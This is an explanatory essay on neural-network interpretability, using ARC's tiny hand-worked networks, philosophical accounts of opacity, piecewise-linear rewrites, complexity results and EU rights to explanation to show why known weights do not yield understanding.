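# Why deep neural networks are not fully black boxes, and what it takes to explain their computations step by step

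## What is known about a trained neural network?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. During training, a computer automatically adjusts the numbers that control these calculations until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. Deep neural networks, which have several layers of calculations between input and output, run today's chatbots, image generators and speech recognisers. People often call such a network a black box because no person writes the rule it ends up following.

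People can see what goes on inside a trained neural network, so it is not a black box in that sense. For large networks, though, it is still mostly true that nobody can explain, in terms a person could follow, why the network gave a particular answer. Interpretability is the field that tries to use what can be seen inside networks to explain what they compute.

### The literal meaning of "black box"

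In engineering, a black box is a system known only by its inputs and outputs. W. Ross Ashby, an early theorist of control systems, gave the standard picture in 1956. An experimenter flips the switches on a sealed device of unknown origin, notes what sounds or movements follow, and gradually builds up a rule for predicting them. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that indefinitely many different circuits can produce the same outward behaviour, so an observer can't determine from a record of inputs and outputs, however long, which mechanism is inside.

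Someone who has a trained network has its architecture, which is the plan of its parts and connections, and every number set during training. They can run the network on an input, stop after any step, read the values computed so far, change one of them and let the run continue. In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, Chirimuuta (2020) concludes that it would be wrong to call artificial networks literally black boxes, because their builders know so much about their architecture and workings. Chirimuuta also quotes two theoretical neuroscientists, Gao and Ganguli, who say that researchers know every connection in a network, the behaviour of every neuron, the rule that trained it and all the data it was trained on, but still lack a meaningful understanding of how it works.

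Some writers go further and call networks white boxes, an engineering term for systems whose internal design can be inspected. *quick takes on ai is easy to control*, a reply to one such essay, grants that having the weights is a reason for hope, but argues that there is a "huge gap between having the weights and understanding what's going on in there".

Not everyone has that access. A person who uses a network only through a company's app or programming interface sees the input and output but none of the steps between, so for that person the network is a black box. Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was a black box to nearly everybody outside the company for ten days. According to the launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), people could at first use the model only through the company's own apps and interface, with the weights to follow by 27 July.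 *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) dates the announcement to 16 July and the public release of the weights and configuration to 26 July. The network was presumably the same on both days, but more people could look inside it after the release. Moonshot has since released the weights of a successor, K3.1 Pro, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

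The strongest models are mostly closed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a 1 September ranking in which the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distinguishes secrecy from complexity as reasons a model can be a black box, a distinction that *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) takes up. Her example of secrecy is a program that courts use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. Its owner keeps it private, though its documentation suggests that it is not especially complicated. Publishing the formula would solve the problem of secrecy, but it would do much less to explain a network with trillions of weights.

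### Neurons and weights

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, a small piece of arithmetic that owes its name to a loose analogy with brain cells. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear rule, the activation function. With inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, it computes

f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

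where the w's are the weights, b is the bias and f is the activation function. The result, for a particular input, is the neuron's activation. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, define a whole network as the repeated composition of such neurons, with the output of one serving as an input to another.

A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, ReLU(5) is 5 and ReLU(−5) is 0. The function f must be nonlinear because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, so otherwise many layers could compute no more than a single layer.

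Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input variables, which may be pixels, word pieces or plain numbers, and the last produces an output score, or logit, for each possible answer. In the simplest case, the network's answer is the one with the highest score. The architecture and weights together make up the network's functional form, the exact formula that computes the output from the input.

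### A network of ten weights

*AlgZoo* is a collection of very small networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that looks for mathematical explanations of what networks do. One of them is small enough to work through with pencil and paper. It has two neurons, ten weights and no biases, and its task is to identify which of two numbers is smaller. ARC trained a version that is wrong about once in 13,000 tries, worked out how it operates, and then chose round-numbered weights by hand with which the network makes no errors. The ten-weight network is the version with these hand-set weights.

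The network reads the first number, p, and then the second, q. The same two neurons, A and B, work at both readings, and at the second they also take in their own earlier values. Two of the ten weights bring in the number being read (+1 into A, −1 into B). Four carry the old values of A and B forward into the new ones, and the last four turn the final values into scores. Written out, the whole computation is:

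- After p: A = ReLU(p) and B = ReLU(−p).
- After q: new A = ReLU(−A + B + q) and new B = ReLU(A − B − q), both from the old values.
- Score for "the first is smaller": A − B. Score for "the second is smaller": B − A.

If p = 3 and q = 1, then after the first reading A is 3 and B is 0. After the second, A is ReLU(−3 + 0 + 1) = ReLU(−2) = 0, and B is ReLU(3 − 0 − 1) = ReLU(2) = 2. The scores are −2 for "the first is smaller" and 2 for "the second is smaller", so the network correctly picks the second. Two more runs show the other order and a pair of negative numbers.

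| p, q | A, B after p | A, B after q | Score: first is smaller | Score: second is smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 1, 3 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 2 | −2 |
| −2, −5 | 0, 2 | 0, 3 | −3 | 3 |

The table is correct, but a reader could check a thousand more rows without seeing why the network works. The reason follows from the identity ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, which holds for any number x. When x ≥ 0, the left side is x − 0, and when x < 0, it is 0 − (−x). So after the first reading, A − B equals p. Substituting p for A − B in the second step gives ReLU(q − p) for the new A and ReLU(p − q) for the new B. By the same identity, the two scores are q − p and p − q.

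The network subtracts one number from the other and bases its answer on the sign of the result. This description explains the network in a way that a list of its arithmetic operations does not. It also explains why the network uses a pair of ReLU neurons, which looks arbitrary in the list. A ReLU neuron cannot output a negative number, so the network needs two of them to represent a difference that may be positive or negative.

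Chirimuuta borrows a test for this kind of knowledge from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. The short sentence passes this test because anyone who has it can tell at once that adding 100 to both inputs won't change the scores, that swapping the inputs will swap the scores, and that the output will be least decisive when the inputs are close. Someone with only the ten weights would have to run each case.

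As with Shannon's circuits, networks with different weights can give the same outputs. If we double every weight leading into A from elsewhere, halve every weight leading from A to elsewhere, and leave A's weight onto itself unchanged, all the outputs stay the same. ARC uses this kind of rescaling to put its trained networks into a standard form. A user who sees only the outputs therefore cannot tell which of these sets of weights the network has, but anyone with the file can read them.

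### How training sets the weights

Training, rather than a person, sets the weights of a large network. It starts with arbitrary weights, a set of examples with known answers, and a loss, which measures how bad the current outputs are. For its small networks, ARC used a standard loss called softmax cross-entropy. Softmax turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of −2 and 2 become about 1.8% and 98.2%. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the right answer, so it is about 0.018 if the right answer scored 2. If the scores are 3 and 2.9 and the right answer has the higher one, its probability is only about 52% and the loss is about 0.64.

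The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. In the run with 3 and 1, the weight from B to the second score has a gradient of about −0.036, so raising that weight slightly lowers the loss. Raising it from 1 to 1.1, for example, lowers the loss by a little over 0.003. The gradient isn't zero even though the answer was already right, because this loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in that answer. Gradient descent, the usual training method, computes the gradients over a batch of examples, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Developers then test the trained network on examples they kept out of training.

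A developer can also record the starting weights, the order of the examples, and every weight update. Stein and Raidl note that designers with full access to the learning process may still not understand how the network learned.

### From ten weights to trillions

Most large language models are transformers, which use the same kind of arithmetic. A transformer splits text into word pieces, or tokens, and represents each one by a long list of numbers. In the standard design, this list, called the residual stream, passes through every layer in turn, and each layer takes it as input and adds its output to it. A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For each token, several attention heads compute how much weight to give each earlier token, then add a weighted mixture of information from those tokens. The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), consists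 of ordinary neurons and processes each position separately. At the end, the network converts the stream at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software uses these scores to pick the next token.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card that accompanies the weights, describes a model with 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers, 96 attention heads and a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. Nearly all its layers divide the MLP into 896 "experts" and select 16 of them for each token, so 104 billion weights take part in processing a token. The model also departs from the plain residual stream. According to Moonshot AI, its layers selectively retrieve the outputs of earlier layers instead of adding them all up uniformly, as in the standard design.

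Anyone with enough hardware can download these numbers and recompute every intermediate value, apart from rounding differences. Doing this by hand for a single token would take about 3,300 years, at one multiplication per second and one multiplication per active weight. The result would be a table like the one above, without a short sentence describing it.

### Four questions about a decision

Anyone who has a network can change its parts as well as read them, so experiments are easy to run. The simplest is ablation, which means removing or zeroing a part of the network to see what changes. In the example with p = 3 and q = 1, setting A to zero just after the first reading leaves both neurons at 0. When 1 comes in, A becomes 1 and B stays at 0. The scores are then 1 and −1, and the network wrongly picks the first number. Zeroing A after the second reading changes nothing, because A is already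 at 0. Even in a network this small, what neuron A does depends on the moment and on the input.

When p is positive, only neuron A stores it, so wiping A in the first ablation makes the network compute its output as if p were 0. A pattern inside a network that represents something in this way is called a feature. Here the feature is the difference A − B, a direction across two neurons, which represents p whether it is positive or negative.

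Someone who asks why the network chose the second number may want any of four kinds of answer, each of which compares the actual run with a different alternative. An attribution is an answer that divides responsibility for the choice among parts.

To find which inputs a decision was due to, we can change each input and see whether the answer changes. Changing p from 3 to 0 flips the answer, while changing q from 1 to 0 leaves it the same, with a wider margin. But changing p from 3 to 2 also leaves the answer the same, so whether the decision was due to p depends on the reference value, or baseline, we choose.

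Which features? Now the input stays as it was and a value inside the network changes, as in the ablation of A.

To find which weights the result depends on, we can keep the input fixed and change the network's formula. If we set the weight that carries the old A into the new B to zero, both scores become 0, so neither option scores higher.

Asking which training examples led to a network's behavior means comparing the network with one that the same training would have produced from different data, such as the same data with one example missing. The question doesn't apply to the hand-set weights, since nobody trained them, but it does apply to ARC's trained version. For a large model, it is often the question that outsiders are worst placed to study, even when they have all the weights. Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the recipe for its training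 data.

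## Why is a network hard to understand when every weight is known?

Large neural networks suffer from practical opacity: people have the complete formula but can't follow the reasons for an output. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes both halves of this. Mathematically, a network is "fully transparent", but its logic is largely "semantically unintelligible". People generally cannot translate the formula into statements about tumours, sentences or whatever else the inputs represent, so they don't understand how the parts contribute to the output. (Duede thinks scientists can make sound discoveries with such networks all the same.)

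### Too many steps to check

The obvious reason is the network's size. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave a definition of opacity that later authors have applied to networks. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that matter for knowing whether and why the result holds. He calls it essentially epistemically opaque if the person, given the kind of creature they are, could never know them all.

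On this definition, opacity depends on the person and the time. The ten-weight network is opaque to someone who has just received the list of weights, and much less so once they notice that A − B equals p. Recomputing a single Kimi K3 token by hand would take thousands of years, so the model is essentially opaque to humans if every multiplication is a relevant element. It is less clear whether every multiplication is relevant. Humphreys says relevance depends on the kind of process, and notes that one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to include.

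Some computations are far too long to check by hand but still not mysterious, so length can't be the whole problem. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) discusses the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1977 Appel and Haken proved it by having a computer work through 1,834 cases, which took over a month. No human has checked the whole proof. But Appel and Haken knew what the program was doing at every point, because it went through each case as they would have themselves.

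Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network that has learned from examples to recognise which cases are colourable and has never made a mistake in tests. A mathematician might be able to tell which case the network was processing, but not how it was reaching its answer.

Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that someone with a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would have "a mountain of computer tape" and no obvious way to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. The tape has every step, but the person reading it also needs the right concepts. For the ten-weight network, the useful concept is the difference A − B, which doesn't appear in the list of weights.

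### Knowing the rule

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) distinguishes three ways of knowing a program. Algorithmic transparency means knowing the high-level rule that turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that rule. Run transparency means knowing what happened in one particular run, including the hardware and the data.

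| Form of transparency | The ten-weight network | A large trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Subtract one number from the other and look at the sign | The rule is mostly unknown |
| Structural | Two ReLU neurons together hold a difference that may be positive or negative | Anyone with the file can read the parts, but how they work together is mostly unknown |
| Run | The activations for 3 and 1, step by step | Whoever runs the network can record every activation |

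Creel argues that people can have any one of these without the others. Run transparency matters when something goes wrong outside the program, as when cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope. Reading the code would not reveal that fault. But even a perfect record of a run does not supply the rule. Humphreys had suggested that slowing a computation down until a person could examine each step would make it transparent. Creel replies that the person might still not understand how the steps interact, or how much each one contributed to the result.

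Creel allows that, at least for smaller networks, tracing every neuron's response counts in one sense as knowing how the code works. Duede is stricter and says that networks lack structural transparency too. That seems right in the sense that matters here, since it's hard to know how weights carry out a rule without knowing the rule.

### Short code and a long result

The procedure that trains a network is much easier to understand than the network it produces. Duede and Davey point out that students in a first machine learning class often have to write their own version of the training procedure. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They think a meaningful understanding requires a compact description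 and that a trained network may not have one.

Their argument starts with games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for playing Go well, though people have long tried in books, and a network that plays well reflects the complexity of the game. Recognising objects may be even harder to reduce to rules, because so many of the relevant facts are arbitrary. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and one is red in a famous song. Nobody could work these facts out from a general principle, so a system that uses them has to store them.

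Lillicrap and Kording also doubt that a few summary quantities could describe a brain the way temperature describes a gas, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable while each brain cell may be unique. The weights of a trained network are not interchangeable either.

This is a good argument against expecting a short description of everything a large network does. It is a weaker argument against expecting to explain a single answer, which may depend on only a few of the stored facts. A telephone directory doesn't compress well, but it is easy to explain how someone found a number in it. Lillicrap and Kording themselves leave open that people may one day develop an intermediate language for describing trained networks.

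### Are simpler models clearer?

One remedy is to use a simpler kind of model, usually a linear model or a decision tree. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, while a decision tree reaches an answer through a series of questions. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton doubts that either is easy to understand just because of its form.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls a model simulatable if a person could step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The ten-weight network has both properties, although the second depends on knowing what the difference A − B stands for. In large networks, one neuron often helps represent several unrelated things, so its value has no single intuitive explanation.

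A linear model with a million inputs isn't simulatable, and its weights can be misleading. In Lipton's example of a model that predicts flu from vaccination, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Lipton's earlier KDnuggets essay, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, describes a diabetes model in which sugar intake might be expected to have a large positive weight. If the model also includes blood glucose, which predicts diabetes much better, the weight shifts from sugar intake to blood glucose. Lipton concludes that very large linear models and deep decision trees could be less transparent than a compact network.

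Zerilli defends more of the usual view in *Explaining machine learning decisions*. A model is tractable if a computer can run it, intelligible if a person can inspect its parts, and fathomable if a person can take it in all at once. Simple linear regression has all three properties. A long list of rules is tractable and intelligible, but too big to fathom. Zerilli classes deep networks, like human beings, as only tractable.

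Zerilli is right that networks are harder to take apart than big linear models, because their inputs interact. In a linear model, each input adds its weight times its value to the total, whatever the other inputs are. In a network, changing one input can switch off a neuron through which another input was affecting the output. But linear models can be hard to understand too. In Lipton's flu example, someone can know exactly what vaccination added to a score without knowing why its weight is negative.

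Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that it's a mistake to call networks unexplained. They say a more complicated explanation may be harder to understand, but it is still an explanation. If a conclusion follows from one law, it also follows from twenty smaller laws that together imply that law. On their account, a full list of a network's operations already explains its output, and interpretation then turns that explanation into one that people understand better.

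The disagreement is partly about the word "explanation", since Erasmus and colleagues accept that complexity harms understanding. Their definition of interpretation is still useful, because it suggests rewriting a network's formula as something more familiar without losing accuracy.

### Rewriting a network exactly

ReLU networks turn out to be linear models in pieces. For any given input, each ReLU neuron is either on, and passes its sum through unchanged, or off, and outputs zero. Once we know which neurons are on, nothing nonlinear remains, and the whole network reduces to a formula

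y = Tx + t

where x is the list of inputs, y is the list of outputs, and the numbers in T and t come from the weights and biases. As *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) sets out, all the inputs that switch on the same neurons form a region with flat sides, and one such formula holds throughout it.

The ten-weight network has four of these regions. Whether p is positive or negative determines which neuron is on after the first reading, and whether q is above or below p determines which is on after the second. In all four regions, the score for "the first is smaller" is q − p. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) distinguishes activation regions, where the same neurons are on, from linear regions, where the same formula holds. The ten-weight network's four activation regions form a single linear region. In larger networks,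 the numbers of activation regions and linear regions are usually very similar.

The same facts can be written as a decision tree. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) showed how to write networks in this form, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (Villani and McBurney, 2023) proved that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree. Each branch point tests whether a weighted sum of the inputs is positive, and each endpoint has a linear formula for the output. In the ten-weight network's tree, the first test is whether p is positive and the second is whether q is greater than p. All four endpoints have the formula q − p, so the first test doesn't affect the output and is there only because of how the neurons divide up the computation.

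Villani and McBurney regard such a tree as a white box that lets people fully understand the network's behaviour, though they acknowledge that finding and storing all the regions is a challenge. The challenge is severe for any sizeable network. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) showed that a related kind of network with M neurons can represent a tree with 2^M endpoints, which is over a billion for 30 neurons. Researchers who want people to be able to follow their trees keep them small. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its trees.

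### Why the regions multiply

Depth can make the number of regions grow exponentially. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* gives an example with one input between 0 and 1 and four ReLU neurons in each layer. The first layer's weights make its combined output rise from 0 to 1 and fall back to 0 twice as the input increases. This zigzag has four straight pieces, each covering the whole range from 0 to 1. The second layer does the same to the first layer's output, so it repeats the whole zigzag on each of the four pieces, making 16. After L layers there are 4^L pieces, so ten layers, with forty neurons in total, produce more than a million.

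*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) describes the general process as folding. Each layer folds its input space so that different points land on the same spot. Whatever later layers do at that spot, they do to every point folded onto it, just as one hole punched through folded paper becomes several when you unfold the sheet.

The zigzag needs carefully chosen weights, and ordinary networks have far fewer regions than the maximum. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that in networks with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a straight line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted the activation regions in two-dimensional slices of the input space. The count started at about half the square of the number of neurons, or about 1,800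 for a network with 60 neurons, and changed little during training.

The decision tree still doesn't work as an explanation, because real inputs have many more than two dimensions. The standard digit images have 784 pixels. With that many inputs, even a single layer of 60 randomly set neurons generally divides the input space into 2^60 regions, which is over a billion billion.

Even a network with a large number of regions can be easy to understand. The ten-layer zigzag has over a million regions, but "apply the same zigzag ten times" describes it completely. That repetition would be hard to see in a list of regions, just as the subtraction is hard to see in the tree for the ten-weight network.

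### A linear formula for one prompt

Language models mostly use smoother functions than ReLU, so they don't divide into linear regions as ReLU networks do. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, found a way to write a model's output as a linear function for one prompt at a time. The method freezes the nonlinear part of each operation at the value it has for that prompt. For example, Swish, a common activation function, multiplies x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. When x is 2, that number is about 0.88 and the output is about 1.76. Treating 0.88 as a constant gives the linear function 0.88x, which matches Swish at 2 but not at −2, where it gives −1.76 instead of about −0.24.

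Golden froze the corresponding parts of attention and of the steps that rescale activations. This gives one matrix (a grid of numbers) for each token of the prompt. Multiplying each token's starting numbers by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the model's final output vector, with an error of around one part in a million at ordinary numerical precision. Golden tested the method on models with up to 70 billion weights.

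The rewriting is nearly exact but hardly shorter. For a model with 3 billion weights, each matrix has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, or more than nine million entries, and every new prompt needs new matrices. Golden then simplified the result by analysing these matrices, and found that a few directions account for most of what each one does. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", some of these directions correspond to plausible next words such as "most". The rewriting also doesn't explain the frozen values, which include how much attention the model paid to each earlier token, a large part of what someone would want explained.

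### How hard is it to compute an explanation?

Researchers can also define exactly what counts as an explanation and ask how long a computer would need to find one. One candidate is a sufficient reason, which is a set of input variables whose current values guarantee the output, whatever values the other variables take. When the ten-weight network gets p = 3 and q = 1, neither value is a sufficient reason by itself, because a large enough change in the other would flip the answer. If q could never exceed 2, then p = 3 would be a sufficient reason.

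In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló and colleagues studied how hard it is to tell whether a given decision has a sufficient reason with at most k variables, when all inputs are 0 or 1. A sufficient reason is a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. For a linear classifier, a computer can answer in polynomial time, so the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a class of decision diagrams that includes decision trees, the question is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. For ReLU networks with several layers, it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. For these networks, even checking a proposed sufficient reason can be hard, because if it leaves 100 variables free, any of their 2^100 combinations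 might change the output.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied the search for circuits, which are connected sets of a network's parts that together carry out one task. They proved that many versions of this search are intractable in ordinary multilayer networks. Many remain intractable even when certain features of the network or circuit are small, or when an approximate answer is enough, but some more modest searches are tractable.

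These theorems concern the worst case. If P and NP differ, as most experts believe, every method for finding the smallest sufficient reason for a network's decision will be slow or wrong in some cases. But the theorems don't show that any particular trained network is a hard case, and the ten-weight network isn't. Training may produce networks regular enough to make the search easy, and only work on actual networks can settle that. A person may also be content with a fairly small explanation instead of the smallest.

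### The legal duty to explain

European law also distinguishes a formula from an explanation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people who are subject to certain automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how the assessment worked.

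On 27 February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. By that standard, even a complete and accurate log of a network's activations is not an explanation. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. A firm that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

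Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is a related rule. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that an organisation bases on certain high-risk AI systems. A person who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, which are in a different chapter from Article 86.

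Lipton raised a problem with such rights in 2016. An explanation might satisfy the person who asked for it without being correct, and nobody had settled how to prove an explanation correct. Lipton thought a useful explanation would have to make claims that could turn out false and give the person a way to contest them. The kind of statement the Court suggested can meet that standard. If a lender tells an applicant that another 200 euros of monthly income would have changed the result, anyone with access to the model can check by raising the income by that amount and running the model again.

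## What does a complete explanation contain, and which networks have one?

A complete explanation of a network has to cover every input the network might receive. Raising an applicant's income by 200 euros and running the model again tests only one statement about one decision. Giving a complete explanation requires choosing the units in which to describe the computation, stating what each unit computes and how the units connect, and then deriving the network's behaviour from this in fewer steps than running every case would take.

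For the hand-set ten-weight network, the unit is the difference A − B, and a derivation of a few lines covers infinitely many pairs of numbers. The list of weights also gives units (the neurons), what they compute and how they connect. It is not a complete explanation only because it lacks a short derivation.

Trained networks are harder to explain completely because they make mistakes. A derivation concluding that a network subtracts doesn't explain why the network gets some subtractions wrong.

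### An explanation as an estimate

ARC's definition of an explanation takes the mistakes into account. It defines an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate of how well the network does its task, usually of its accuracy. "Mechanistic" means that the estimate is deduced from the weights and structure, rather than found by sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and counting the right answers. If the network chooses among ten positions, a very crude mechanistic estimate of its accuracy is 10%, which doesn't require looking at any weights.

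One way to judge such an estimate is by its error for a given amount of computing. Sampling gets more accurate with more runs, and a mechanistic estimate should also improve with more computing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computing, given suitable advice about the network. The reasoning is that choosing what to check should never be worse than checking at random.

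*Returning to ARC* (2026), an essay by ARC's executive director, argues from experience in mathematics and physics that such explanations exist. If simulated billiard balls keep drifting to one side of the table, for example, people eventually work out why, and their calculations then roughly agree with the simulation. Trained networks are more complex, but the essay considers it very likely that they can be explained in the same way. It gives less than even odds to the further claim that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the network by training.

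ARC's test is stricter than the everyday idea of understanding, because someone may know a good deal about how a network works and still be unable to calculate its accuracy. It is also looser, because a computer could produce an excellent estimate through steps that no person can follow, and ARC says that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for its approach. The test concerns performance over a whole range of inputs, so an explanation that passes may not show why the network rejected a particular applicant. The test's great advantage is that an explanation can't pass just by sounding plausible.

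### Counting surprise

ARC's other measure is surprise accounting. An outcome with a probability of one half carries one bit of surprise, one with a probability of one quarter carries two bits, and so on. The total for an explanation is the surprise in the explanation itself, from every check that could have come out differently, plus the surprise that remains about the behaviour given the explanation.

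ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* analyzes a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each output counts as one bit of surprise, like a coin flip, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Describing this takes 1 bit and reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, for a total of about 107. Two halves of the circuit feed this gate, and the NOT gates in one half follow a regular pattern relative to those in the other. Describing that pattern takes 15 bits and reduces the surprise by only slightly more than that. Another 7 bits describe the fact that wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. Together, these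 patterns imply that one half always outputs the opposite of the other, so the final OR always outputs TRUE. The total is now 23 bits, with no surprise left.

So an observation can have almost no value until somebody makes the next one. This is a reason to judge partial accounts of a network cautiously, since a low score may mean the account is wrong or only unfinished.

Surprise accounting also provides a standard for full understanding. ARC says that people fully understand a network when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. If a network has only memorised unrelated facts, such as Lillicrap and Kording's arbitrary facts about balloons, a lookup table may meet that standard because no shorter explanation exists.

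The bit counts depend on which alternatives are considered possible. Counting the OR gate as 1 bit assumes that it had to be either an AND or an OR, with equal chances. If five kinds of gate had been equally likely, the same observation would have counted as more than 1 bit. There is no agreed way to choose the list of possibilities.

### The trained network with ten weights

ARC's trained ten-weight network has the same layout as the hand-set one, but its weights are not round numbers. After rescaling the neurons so that the input weights are +1 and −1, the second step looks like this:

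new A = ReLU(−αA + βB + q)

new B = ReLU(γA − δB − q)

Here α and δ are between 0 and 1, while β and γ are at least 1. In the hand-set network, all four equal 1. The network's margin in favor of "the second is smaller" is vB − uA, where u and v are positive and come from the last four weights.

If p is positive, A is p and B is 0 after the first reading, and the second reading leads to one of three linear regions.

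| Value of q | Neurons that are on | Margin for "the second is smaller" |
|---|---|---|
| Below αp | B | v(γp − q) |
| Between αp and γp | A and B | (αu + γv)p − (u + v)q |
| Above γp | A | u(αp − q) |

The network is right throughout the first row, where q is smaller than p and the margin is always positive, and throughout the last row, where q is larger than p and the margin is always negative. Mistakes can happen only in the middle region, which contains the line where the two numbers are equal. The network would be right there too if αu + γv exactly equaled u + v, but training brought them to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹). Negative values of p give three more regions that work the same way.

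The network therefore switches its answer at a line such as q = 1.0005p instead of q = p, so it would get the pair 1 and 1.0002 wrong. The angle between the two lines is about 1/4,096 of a radian. The lines enclose one wedge for positive p and one for negative p, which together take up about 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π radians in a full circle. ARC draws its inputs from a normal distribution that is the same in every direction, so the share of wrong answers is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the rate ARC measured. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to get as close.

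ARC counts the surprise as follows. Checking the signs of ten weights, and whether each of α, β, γ and δ is above or below 1, costs 14 bits. Checking which of p and q has the larger coefficient in each of the four outer regions costs 4. Checking that the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in both middle regions costs 11 bits each, or 22. The total is about 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over. (The table suggests that 36 might do, because the four comparisons in the outer regions follow from the four comparisons with 1.)

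ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. It thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, since training probably had to push those coefficients together. But the explanation takes the trained weights as given, so it doesn't cover why the gap was 1 part in 2,048 when training stopped.

Checking every region won't scale far, because as networks get deeper, the checks would soon take up more bits than the weights.

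### From 32 weights to 432

The next network that ARC studied has four neurons and 32 weights. It takes three numbers and picks out the second largest, with 98.5% accuracy. ARC avoided checking every region by using approximate symmetries, which are parts of the network that do nearly the same thing when the inputs or neurons switch roles. The resulting estimates are roughly as good as those from sampling with the same amount of compute. ARC says it "more-or-less" understands this network, but is less sure of that than for the ten-weight one. The analysis was at least good enough to build an improved version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

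A third network has 16 neurons and 432 weights. It takes ten numbers as input and again outputs the position of the second largest, with 95.3% accuracy. ARC found several neurons in this network with clear functions.

Neurons 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far. With their weights rounded, each new number x changes them like this:

new N2 = ReLU(N2 + N4)

new N4 = ReLU(x − N2 − N4)

If N2 + N4 is the old maximum, then N2 takes over that value, and N4 becomes the amount by which x exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't. Their sum is then the new maximum. (Both neurons start at zero, so the maximum counts zero as one of the numbers.)

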